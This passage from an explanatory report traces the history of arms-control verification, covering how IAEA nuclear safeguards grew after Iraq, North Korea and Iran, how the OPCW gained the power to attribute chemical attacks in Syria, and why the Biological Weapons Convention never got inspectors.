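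The inspection rules had made Iraq's deception easier. *Iran and the Evolution of Safeguards* (Hibbs 2015) explains that states did not have to submit the earliest stages of uranium processing to routine declaration and inspection, and Iraq used this gap to supply its secret programme. Iraq also did much of the work in places normally closed to inspectors. The agency could in theory have requested a special inspection, but it had largely avoided doing so because governments considered it confrontational. Even a bolder agency might not have known where to look, since American intelligence had also underestimated the programme.

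Even the material that inspectors counted was at risk of being used for a weapon. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash project to build a single bomb from its inspected reactor fuel between two inspectors' visits. The Gulf War interrupted the project before it succeeded.

Inspectors got access to the hidden sites because Iraq had lost the war. On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire. It required Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons programme, put the IAEA's Director General in charge of verifying this, and allowed inspectors to visit sites that Iraq had not declared. Iraq still resisted. In June soldiers fired warning shots as a team photographed trucks carrying away separation equipment, and in September Iraqi officials held inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days after the inspectors found documents about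 the weapons work.

The inspectors therefore relied on intelligence from foreign governments, a binding resolution and the threat of renewed force. The IAEA had none of these under its ordinary agreements, and the resolution applied only to Iraq, so any lasting improvement would have to work in countries that had not lost a war.

### The first reforms, and North Korea's refusal

The agency's staff and member states moved fairly quickly. *Proactive or Reactive*, Mayhew's history of attempts to improve safeguards, dates the first formal proposals to October 1991. In February 1992 the board reaffirmed the agency's right to special inspections and agreed that states should provide the designs of new nuclear plants earlier. Many states had previously provided them only about six months before nuclear material arrived. Under the new rule they were to inform the agency once they had decided to build,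 which could give inspectors years to study a plant and plan how to monitor it.

The Director General, Hans Blix, had less success when he asked more of the nuclear-weapon states. He wanted all states, including those with nuclear weapons, to report more about early uranium processing, and he proposed new reports on trade in sensitive equipment. In February 1993 the board endorsed only a voluntary reporting scheme.

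By then the agency needed its right to special inspections. North Korea had declared in 1992 that it had separated plutonium once, producing about 90 grams. Inspectors took environmental samples by wiping surfaces with cloth, and analysis of the particles suggested that it had done so several times. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from this work. Blix asked to visit both, and the board supported him later that month.

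North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT. The board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which called on it to cooperate but imposed no penalty. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium programme, but inspectors never determined how much plutonium it had already made. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

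This outcome is mixed evidence about the reforms. The new sampling technique worked very well, producing evidence that Mayhew calls incontrovertible, but the reaffirmed legal power did not get inspectors in. The agency has not forced a special inspection on an unwilling state since. Because inspectors use this power only when they already suspect a serious violation, using it is bound to look like an accusation.

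### Programme 93+2 and the need for new consent

Reformers therefore wanted wider access that would be routine and less accusatory. In December 1993 the agency launched Programme 93+2, which was meant to last two years. Its deadline fell in 1995, when NPT members had to decide whether to extend the treaty, and this put pressure on the staff to produce results.

The programme's proposals were grouped by the authority they required. Some, such as environmental sampling and judging a state as a whole instead of plant by plant, needed no new agreement. In June 1995 the board took note of the Director General's plan to start using these measures.

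Other proposals, including regular access to places without nuclear material and reports on a much wider range of activities, needed a new legal instrument. States might have allowed some of this informally, and several had let inspectors make extra visits. But Hibbs reports that the agency's staff wanted a formal commitment, because a state could withdraw informal permission at any time.

Dividing the package meant that opponents of new obligations could not delay the measures that were already legal. It also made it easier for some states to claim later that the duty to check completeness came only from the new instrument. Rockwood answers that the duty already existed and the instrument supplied better tools for carrying it out.

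A special committee of the board negotiated the new text, the Additional Protocol, in four sessions between July 1996 and April 1997. Mayhew attributes its success to years of earlier consultation, a clear mandate and a draft to work from. Delegates argued mostly about technical and legal details. Some states wanted the protocol to be compulsory, but others insisted on keeping it voluntary, which helped it pass. The board approved it on 15 May 1997, just over six years after Resolution 687.

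### What the Additional Protocol allows

The protocol closes many of the gaps that Iraq had used. According to NTI (2021), an American nuclear security non-profit, it opens the whole fuel cycle to inspectors and requires a state to report related research, even if the work involves no nuclear material, as well as the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. The state must also give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, which makes it harder to delay a visit by delaying the paperwork.

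Inspectors already at a nuclear site can ask to enter any other building there with two hours' notice. In other cases, they must normally give 24 hours' notice. At Tuwaitha, the two-hour rule would have let inspectors ask to enter the buildings they had never been inside.

The agency can also ask to take environmental samples at places the state has not declared. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the agency's question another way, for example by allowing sampling nearby. This provision helps inspectors more than any other to check whether a declaration is complete.

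Inspectors may not use this wider access "mechanistically or systematically". Outside nuclear sites and mines, they generally need a specific question or an inconsistency in the state's information, and they must first give the state a chance to explain it. The state can also insist on managed access to protect military or commercial secrets, for example by covering equipment or switching off a computer screen. Without these protections, many governments would probably have refused to sign.

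After using the protocol in a country for several years, the agency may reach what it calls the "broader conclusion", that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It can then make fewer routine visits. Rockwood gives the example of a power reactor that uses low-enriched uranium. If the agency is satisfied that the country has no hidden plant for separating plutonium, it might inspect the reactor once a year instead of four times. Accepting the protocol's more intrusive checks can thus reduce routine inspections, which gives honest states a practical reason to join.

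### Who has accepted it

By 30 June 2025 the protocol was in force in 144 states, 138 of which had comprehensive agreements, according to the IAEA. That is wide adoption for a voluntary measure, although it took 28 years. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* shows how much the pace varied. Australia signed in September 1997 and had the protocol in force by December. Armenia signed in the same month but did not bring it into force until 2004. The board approved Algeria's protocol in 2004, but Algeria did not sign it until 2018, and it was still not in force at the end of 2024.

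Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reports that 47 states at that point had a comprehensive agreement without the protocol. They included Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. India and the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT have protocols, but NTI notes that these differ greatly from the standard text.

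The agency does not become confident in a state as soon as the state accepts both agreements. In 2024 the agency reached the broader conclusion for only 75 of the 137 states that had both in force, according to the IAEA. For another 61 it could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful use, which is roughly what it could have said before 1991.

Governments have repeatedly refused to make the protocol compulsory. Russia supports universal acceptance but calls any attempt to impose it inadmissible, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project. The project also reports a complaint that states without nuclear weapons should not have to accept more duties while the nuclear-weapon states fail to disarm. In 2023 the IAEA's General Conference again affirmed that joining is "the sovereign decision of any State".

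The complaint is partly fair, because the NPT is an unequal bargain and the protocol adds obligations for only one side. But the complaint gives a state with something to hide a respectable reason to decline the protocol. Inspectors have the least access in countries that decline it, whatever their reasons.

### Whether safeguards change only after a shock

Mayhew argues that safeguards have evolved largely in reaction to events. His main example is the reforms of the 1990s. Members discussed improvements at the 1990 NPT review conference, before anyone knew what Iraq was hiding, but the conference did not formally adopt the recommendations it had drafted. Some measures might have passed eventually, but Mayhew believes the revelations about Iraq and North Korea created the political support that the larger reform needed.

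His best counter-example concerns countries with little or no nuclear material. Since the early 1970s the agency had offered them a short agreement, the small quantities protocol, that suspended most inspection duties. A state qualified if it held less than certain amounts, such as 1 kg of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, and had no material in a nuclear facility. But the 1974 text also suspended the state's duty to submit an initial inventory and the agency's right to inspect, so the agency could not check whether a state qualified.

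The agency's staff brought the problem to the board without waiting for a country to abuse the loophole. In May 2005 the Director General proposed that the board either stop granting the exemption or rewrite it. In September the board chose to rewrite it. The new text restored the initial inventory and the right to inspect, and the exemption now ends when a state decides to build a nuclear facility rather than when material arrives there.

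The change took only four months from formal proposal to decision, much less time than the Additional Protocol, but it was also a much smaller request because it affected states with almost nothing to inspect. Earlier shocks also had some influence. Iraq had shown that small amounts of material could be useful in weapons research, and the staff had discussed the loophole informally during Programme 93+2, about a decade before they put it to the board.

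The board also could not impose the new text on states that already had the old one. Mayhew counted 26 states that had yet to change or give up the old text, and 15 remained at the end of 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The agency puts mild pressure on these states by refusing to draw safeguards conclusions for them, which it can do without anyone's consent.

A more ambitious attempt failed in the same period. In February 2004 the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed on television to running a network that smuggled nuclear weapons technology. A week later US president George W. Bush proposed a new committee of the IAEA board to strengthen safeguards. The board created it in June 2005, and the agency's staff suggested improvements to sampling laboratories, satellite imagery and information about attempts to buy nuclear equipment. After twelve meetings the committee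 had not agreed on any recommendations.

The committee never agreed on a programme of work. Mayhew blames a vague mandate and bad timing. The 2005 NPT review conference had just ended in bitter disagreement, many states resented the American invasion of Iraq, and developing countries worried about costs and new obligations. Bush had wanted to limit membership to governments "in good standing" with the agency, but other states rejected the restriction.

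Mayhew classes this committee as proactive, but it can at least as easily be seen as a response to Khan's network. If so, the agency failed to reform after one shock but closed a loophole without waiting for another. The standard agreement of 1971 also fits poorly with the theory that inspections grow only in response to shocks. States extended inspection to all nuclear material as part of a larger treaty bargain, before the agency had found any state in violation. Fear of future proliferation was enough to motivate them. The history supports the weaker claim that a shock can create support for new powers, but states still need a clear problem and a workable proposal.

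### Resistance to judging whole states

The agency's staff also tried to build on the reforms by extending a practice that members had already accepted. From 2002 the agency used information about each country as a whole to plan inspections in states that had earned the broader conclusion. In 2010 its safeguards department announced that it would develop this "state-level concept" further and extend it to all states. The department had a financial motive, since demand for inspections was growing while the safeguards budget stayed flat.

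The objections that Russia and others raised in 2012 were partly about fairness. Choosing where to look based on everything inspectors know about a country takes more judgement than counting fuel rods, and some governments feared that political bias or selective intelligence would influence those judgements. They also asked why the staff could introduce such a system without the board's approval. The Director General explained the system in an 11-page report in 2013, which the board took note of but did not endorse.

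Russia's opposition surprised Rockwood because Russia had supported the earlier reforms and, as a nuclear-weapon state, had no comprehensive agreement of its own. She accepts that the agency needed to explain itself better. But she rejects the argument that inspectors may follow up signs of hidden activity and not search for them, since an agency that does not look for such signs is unlikely to find any.

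The practice survived, but some trust was lost. Members had approved the main ideas in the 1990s, when Iraq was a recent memory and the major powers broadly agreed. Twenty years later, the staff could no longer rely on that memory or that agreement. In the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, Russian negotiators insisted on a statement that its inspection measures would set no precedent for other states.

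### Iran, from 2003 to 2026

Iran has tested almost every part of the system. Its comprehensive agreement took effect in 1974, and the IAEA cited it for no violations in the next 29 years. In the 1990s governments passed on hints of undeclared work, but inspectors who visited some of the sites at Iran's invitation could not confirm them. In 2002 foreign intelligence agencies told the IAEA about a large enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. Hibbs stresses that the agency had not found the plant through its own detective work, five years after its board approved the Additional Protocol.

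Iran was not bound by the protocol because it had not signed it. To avoid being reported to the Security Council, Iran promised European governments that it would sign, and it did so in December 2003. It agreed to apply the protocol immediately, before ratification, but has never ratified it.

With wider access, inspectors in Iran visited military and other undeclared sites in 2004, found equipment for separating plutonium and examined work on centrifuges and lasers. Some of the most important discoveries came when Iran admitted that it had deceived the agency about earlier experiments. The protocol made it harder for Iran to maintain a false story, but intelligence from other governments and the threat of a referral also helped the inspectors.

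The arrangement lasted just over two years. In September 2005 the board found Iran in non-compliance, and in February 2006 it asked the Director General to report Iran to the Security Council. Iran suspended the protocol that month. It had accepted the extra inspections to avoid a referral, so after the referral it had less reason to continue them. In 2007 it stopped applying the rule on early design information. In 2009 it disclosed another enrichment plant, at Fordow, that it had been building in secret.

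Iran resumed applying the protocol in January 2016 under the 2015 nuclear agreement, in which it accepted limits on its programme in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. In 2022 Iran removed many of the agency's cameras. Inspectors could still visit declared nuclear sites, but they gradually lost track of things such as how many centrifuges Iran was making.

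On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined the attacks. Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran cited safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks as its reasons.

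Iran had declared a new enrichment site at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing started. As of November 2026, the agency still did not know exactly where the site was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

Attempts to restore inspections had limited success. Iran and the agency reached an agreement in Cairo in September 2025, but it stalled after Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions, as Qazinform's *IAEA urges wider access in Iran as Tehran rejects new resolution* reports. By November inspectors had visited many facilities that the bombing had not damaged. A new war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks again hit nuclear sites.

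The board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council three times before doing so on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Under the Statute the board "shall" report non-compliance, but it has considerable freedom over when, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out. Iran blames the dispute on the attacks. The attacks explain the current lack of access better than they explain the finding of non-compliance, which came before them and concerned older uranium traces.

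The referral will probably achieve less than the one in 2006, after which the Security Council ordered Iran to cooperate and later imposed sanctions. In 2026 Russia and China voted against the referral, and according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the council is unlikely to act because both can veto it. Hibbs had already noticed in the 2000s that the major powers were less united than in earlier cases, such as Iraq and North Korea. They had agreed in those cases that inspections mattered, but Iran could exploit their divisions to delay sanctions. The agency had greater legal powers than in 1991 but less united support for using them.

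In November 2026 the agency reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, though this is not evidence that Iran has diverted any. The agency proposed "incremental steps" towards a return to normal inspections, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, and acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but had no access to other facilities.

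At the IAEA board's meeting on 19 November, the United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Iran's president had said in September that his country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Ten days after the board meeting, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that the IAEA could not demand access to the bombed sites until it had condemned the strikes, according to JNS's *Iran*.

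Much of the concern is about uranium that Iran had enriched to as much as 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of it when the bombing began in June 2025. That amount contains up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs at 25 kg (one "significant quantity") each if Iran enriched it further. The agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, but its inspectors have not been able to visit and measure it. The agency aims to detect the loss of enough uranium for a single bomb within one month.

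## How the chemical weapons inspectorate gained the power to name attackers

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty gives it a stronger right to inspect suspected sites than the IAEA has, but in almost thirty years no government has asked it to use that right. In 2018 its members voted to let it identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria, a power the treaty does not mention. Its investigators have used that power repeatedly.

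### Seventy-two years without inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their production or storage, and it provided no inspectors. States that ratified it often reserved the right to use the weapons against countries outside the agreement, or to retaliate in kind, according to the National Defense University in Washington. Italy used chemical weapons against Abyssinia in the 1930s, although both countries had joined. Japan used them against China during the Second World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union later built larger arsenals that included nerve agents.

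In the 1980s Iraq attacked Iranian troops with mustard gas and nerve agents, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of Kurds in the Iraqi town of Halabja. Experts sent by the UN Secretary-General confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, but they had no right to inspect Iraqi factories.

Diplomats in Geneva were already negotiating a broader ban. In 1984 the United States proposed that any party should be able to demand an inspection of another's sites. The proposal was ambitious, since the two superpowers did not begin even routine inspections of each other's missile sites until 1988. The resulting Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. The attacks of the 1980s probably helped the negotiators, but earlier attacks had produced no inspectors. The end of the Cold War may have mattered as much, because it made the superpowers more willing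 to let inspectors in.

### What the Convention gave its inspectors

The Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. Its 193 members meet in a Conference and elect 41 of themselves to an Executive Council. A Director-General runs the secretariat, which employs the inspectors.

Members must declare their weapons, their weapons factories and many civilian chemical plants. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* explains that civilian plants are included because many toxic chemicals and their ingredients also have peaceful uses. Inspectors regularly visit declared sites to check the declarations. They can send samples to outside laboratories, which must pass regular tests to stay on the OPCW's list.

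By February 2004 inspectors had visited industrial plants 524 times without apparent difficulty, according to the Arms Control Association. By 2023 members had destroyed the stockpiles they had declared. Routine visits can miss undeclared sites, as nuclear inspections did in Iraq, so the treaty's drafters had included challenge inspections as well.

### How a challenge inspection would work

A challenge inspection can cover any place in the accused member's territory or under its control, declared or not. Suppose a government suspects that a neighbour is making nerve agent at an undeclared fertiliser plant. It sends the Director-General and the Executive Council a request naming the site and the airport where inspectors should land. *Article IX*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires the government to explain its suspicion and provide the supporting information.

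The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. To do so, three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) must vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. A divided vote therefore lets the inspection go ahead, whereas in most international bodies it means that nothing happens.

Deadlines in the treaty's verification annex govern the rest of the process. The US site reproduces them under *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

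| Deadline | What must have happened by then |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before inspectors land | The Director-General has told the accused state which site they will visit |
| 12 hours after they land | The state has begun recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 hours after they land | The state has accepted the boundary proposed by the accuser or suggested another that contains it |
| 36 hours after they land | The state has taken the inspectors to the boundary, where they can watch the exits and sample the air and soil |
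| 108 hours after they land | The state has let the inspectors inside |

The accused state can therefore keep inspectors outside for four and a half days, much longer than the Additional Protocol's usual 24 hours' notice. It could use that time to clean up. Inspectors at the boundary may check departing lorries but may not search people or private cars. The delay would probably help a state remove documents more than it would help hide a production line, because chemical traces are hard to scrub out.

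Once inspectors are inside, the state may shield its secrets, as under the Additional Protocol. It may also insist that samples be analyzed only for the presence of chemicals relevant to the treaty. But it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports that British officials who tested the procedure at their own government's facilities concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access.

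Inspectors have 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to more. Their report goes to every member and describes how well the state cooperated. The Executive Council then considers whether the state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, it may have to pay some of the cost. Some draft AI treaties copy this procedure.

### Why no government has asked for one

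No member had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention, and Cuba had accused the United States, but neither accuser asked for an inspection.

Tucker gives several reasons why governments are reluctant to request inspections. A government that makes a request may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. The accuser also risks embarrassment. Tucker thinks inspectors would be unlikely to find chemical-filled munitions and might at best find a pattern of discrepancies. If they found nothing, the accused would claim to have been cleared, even if it had moved the evidence before they arrived.

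Disuse has made the power harder to use. In 2002, some officials and analysts already worried that it would lose all credibility unless someone used it soon. Many members have also neglected the practical preparations that the treaty requires. By May 2025, 51 of them had not named an airport or other point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies inspectors could use. Flights could also be a problem. In the fictional case discussed at Tucker's workshop, the OPCW needed to send 30 inspectors, but the two airlines serving the country each had room for only ten per day.

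Governments have found less confrontational ways to involve the OPCW. After the attack in Salisbury in March 2018, Britain invited OPCW experts to collect and test samples, and they confirmed that a nerve agent had been used. This kind of visit needs the consent of the state where the attack took place, which is usually easy to get, but it does not give inspectors access to the suspected attacker's laboratories.

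The threat of a challenge inspection did not deter Syria. Challenge inspections may still deter other cheating without ever taking place, but there is no good way to count violations that did not happen.

### Investigating attacks in Syria without naming the attacker

In 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,400 civilians, by Asharq Al-Awsat's count. A few weeks later, in September, Syria joined the Convention under threat of American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. Reports of new attacks, many involving chlorine, soon followed.

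In April 2014 the Director-General and Syria's foreign ministry agreed to set up a fact-finding mission, according to The Century Foundation, an American think tank. The Convention does not describe such a mission. The Director-General relied on his general authority to uphold the treaty's purpose, as RUSI's *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point* explains. The mission could determine whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who.

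The UN Security Council filled this gap in 2015 by creating a joint investigation with the OPCW. The investigators blamed Syrian forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Islamic State armed group for others. In October 2017 they concluded that the Syrian government was responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. The investigation needed the consent of all five permanent members of the council to continue. In November 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed its renewal, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament.

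### The vote of June 2018

Supporters of attribution, the naming of those responsible for an attack, then turned to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. The Salisbury poisoning and a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018 prompted eleven countries, including Britain, France and the United States, to ask for a special session of the Conference. The OPCW (2018) announced that the request had the support of the 64 members it needed, a third of the total.

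The session met on 26 and 27 June. Britain and 30 co-sponsors proposed that the secretariat identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Russia and China submitted a rival draft, and five countries proposed amendments to the British one, all of which failed. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session of the Conference* (2018) records 82 votes for the British proposal and 24 against, with 26 abstentions.

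Under the voting rules, decisions of substance need two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, so abstentions do not count. The proposal needed 71 of 106 votes and passed comfortably, but it would have failed if the 26 abstainers had voted against it. It would also have failed as a formal amendment, which required 97 votes in favour and none against.

Under the decision, the secretariat must investigate any case in Syria in which the fact-finding mission determines that someone used or probably used a chemical weapon, unless the earlier joint investigation had already reported on it. Elsewhere, the Director-General may help to identify the attackers if the state where an attack took place asks. The attacker's own government does not have to agree in either situation.

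### Whether the members exceeded the treaty

Opponents argued that members could create this power only by amending the Convention, according to Caitríona McLeish's account of the year for SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. Russia claimed that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states, and that attribution is part of that authority. Iran objected that the Convention gives neither the Director-General nor the secretariat the right to assign responsibility.

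Supporters replied that attribution was within the Convention's scope. The decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), cites articles that allow the Conference to decide any matter related to the Convention and require it to review compliance. It also cites a clause on investigating alleged attacks, which obliges inspectors to report anything that might identify where a weapon came from. The sponsors echoed that clause when they told the secretariat to find perpetrators "by identifying and reporting on all information potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons.

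Russia's argument is the weaker one, because governments still decide on penalties after a report names an attacker. Iran's argument is harder to dismiss, because the clause about a weapon's origin was written for a formal investigation that a member requests, and no member has ever requested one. Still, the Conference can hardly review compliance if it may not ask who broke the rules.

Some countries that were not Russia's allies also did not support the decision. India and South Africa voted against it. Malaysia, where assassins had killed a man with the nerve agent VX in 2017, did not vote for it and later called it a "rushed job".

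Opponents next tried to block funding for the attribution work. In October 2018 the Executive Council voted 27 to 5 for a budget that included this funding, but approval required 28 votes, two-thirds of the Council's full membership. The Conference passed the budget in November by 99 votes to 27. A major review of the Convention that month ended without an agreed report, partly because members still disagreed about attribution. In October 2025 Russia's representative again insisted that the OPCW has no right to identify attackers, according to TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025).

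### What the investigators found, and what followed

The new Investigation and Identification Team published its first report in April 2020, blaming the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. It later blamed Syrian government forces for the attack on Douma and the Islamic State for a mustard gas attack. By January 2026 it had issued five reports that identified the perpetrators in seven cases, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*.

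The team could identify attackers without the accused government's cooperation, because it could study samples, witness interviews, satellite images and weapon fragments. It also did not need a government to make a new accusation each time, because its existing instructions applied once the fact-finding mission had established probable use. This may explain why investigators used a power that the treaty does not mention, while challenge inspections, which it describes in detail, went unused. A challenge inspection needs one government to accept the political risk of making an accusation, whereas 82 governments shared that risk in a single vote in 2018.

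The penalties were modest. After Syria ignored an ultimatum to comply, members suspended its voting rights in 2021 (Stricker, 2025), the first time the OPCW had imposed such a sanction on a member. Syria lost influence in The Hague but did not open its hidden sites. The investigators' evidence may have more effect in court, since the 2018 decision also requires the secretariat to share information with a UN body that prepares cases for prosecution.

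Attribution is less automatic outside Syria. OPCW experts who visited Ukraine in 2024 found a riot-control agent in samples from the front line, but did not say who had used it. The Convention bans the use of such agents as a method of warfare. A challenge inspection there would probably require a ceasefire, according to RUSI. Under the 2018 decision, Ukraine could ask the Director-General for help with attribution without another vote. By July 2025 it was instead seeking a special investigative mechanism, according to the American think tank FDD (2025).

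### Access after Assad

Inspectors gained wide access in Syria only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. His government had declared 26 sites. The OPCW has information suggesting that more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. Challenge inspections were designed for undeclared sites like these. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in 2018 instead of bombing suspected sites after Douma. Assad might well have refused, but that would have clearly breached the treaty.

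The new government invited inspectors in. They visited three times in the spring and early summer of 2025 and have been there continuously since that November. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Members restored Syria's voting rights in July, citing its "constructive engagement", as the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports. In August inspectors confirmed that 42 aerial bombs had been destroyed. The bombs were empty, but this was the first verified destruction of chemical munitions in Syria since 2014.

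On 24 November 2026 the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, announced that earlier that month a team had found what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Syria's delegation reported that it had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The OPCW still does not consider Syria's original declaration accurate and complete. It has resolved only seven of the 26 issues it has raised about the declaration since 2014, and the other 19 may involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions.

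## Why the biological weapons treaty never gained inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, two decades before the chemical treaty, and was the first arms control agreement to ban an entire class of weapons. It has 189 members but no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). The Soviet Union, a founding member, secretly ran a huge weapons programme, and Russia admitted to such work in 1992. Governments then spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have created inspectors, but the United States rejected it in July 2001.

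### A ban that depends on intent

Members may not develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The ban depends on purpose because the same microbes and equipment can serve medicine or war. A laboratory may grow a strain of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. An inspector would have to infer the purpose from quantities, equipment and records.

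The treaty leaves members to police one another. A government that suspects cheating can consult the accused or complain to the UN Security Council. When the treaty was drafted, inspectors would also have had no weapons to count. The United States had already promised to get rid of its arsenal, and no other government acknowledged owning any (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001, *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*).

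### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The city had a military biological laboratory, and American officials suspected a leak. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Other governments had no right to send investigators, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any Security Council attempt to send them.

The dispute lasted until 1992, when Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that offensive biological weapons work had taken place in Sverdlovsk. American scientists began fieldwork there that year and later showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Investigators with access could probably have found the same pattern in 1979.

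The laboratory belonged to the largest biological weapons programme ever known. The Soviet Union had expanded it after signing the treaty, and it came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation. They worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

Even after Yeltsin's admission, the Russian delegation returned to the story about tainted meat during the protocol talks, according to *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004). Ward was deputy head of the American delegation from 1995 until February 2001, and he suspected that Russia was still hiding illegal work.

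### From voluntary reports to a draft protocol

Members first tried to improve the treaty without changing its legal duties. In 1986 they agreed to exchange reports on topics such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and in 1991 they added topics including biodefence, research to protect people from biological attack. The reports are voluntary in practice, and nobody checks them. For decades, fewer than half of the members filed one in a typical year. Pearson and his colleagues, British academics who supported a protocol, called the reports "patchy and variable".

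Many governments wanted to begin negotiating a stronger agreement in 1991, but the United States under President George H. W. Bush blocked them, arguing that international inspectors could not verify the ban. As a compromise, members had a group of scientific experts study possible verification measures in 1992 and 1993. Ward calls the results vague and inconclusive, though the study kept verification under discussion until American policy changed.

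President Bill Clinton's administration also doubted that anyone could fully verify the ban, but it decided that more openness could deter some cheating. In September 1994, after adopting the Chemical Weapons Convention and learning about the Soviet programme and another in Iraq, states agreed to negotiate a legally binding agreement. The discoveries therefore had an effect, though they never led to an inspectorate.

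To start talks, governments had to accept a mandate with incompatible aims. Western governments wanted measures to check compliance. Russia insisted on definitions of the treaty's terms, including permitted quantities of germs. Developing countries wanted help with peaceful biology and fewer restrictions on trade. Every decision needed consensus, so each group could hold up the parts it disliked until it got the parts it wanted.

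In March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a compromise text of more than 200 pages. The table lists the main changes it would have made.

| Task | Under the treaty alone | With the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting relevant sites | Voluntary reports | Compulsory declarations |
| Checking declared sites | No procedure | Occasional visits to randomly selected sites |
| Resolving doubts about a declaration | No procedure | Written questions, then a meeting, then a visit if necessary |
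| Investigating a suspected attack | The UN Secretary-General may send experts if the state concerned invites them | An investigation in the area |
| Investigating a suspected laboratory | Governments may consult or complain to the Security Council | An investigation inside the laboratory |

The protocol would also have let international inspectors visit sites to investigate suspicious disease outbreaks like the one in Sverdlovsk.

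### Why the United States said no

On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the other delegations that his government could not support the text "even with changes". *United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that the United States also rejected any further effort to negotiate such an agreement.

Mahley's main objection was that inspectors would have little chance of catching a state that cheated. He estimated in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of facilities that could be relevant to the treaty, and their number and locations kept changing. A state would declare only a fraction of its facilities, and inspectors would visit only a fraction of those.

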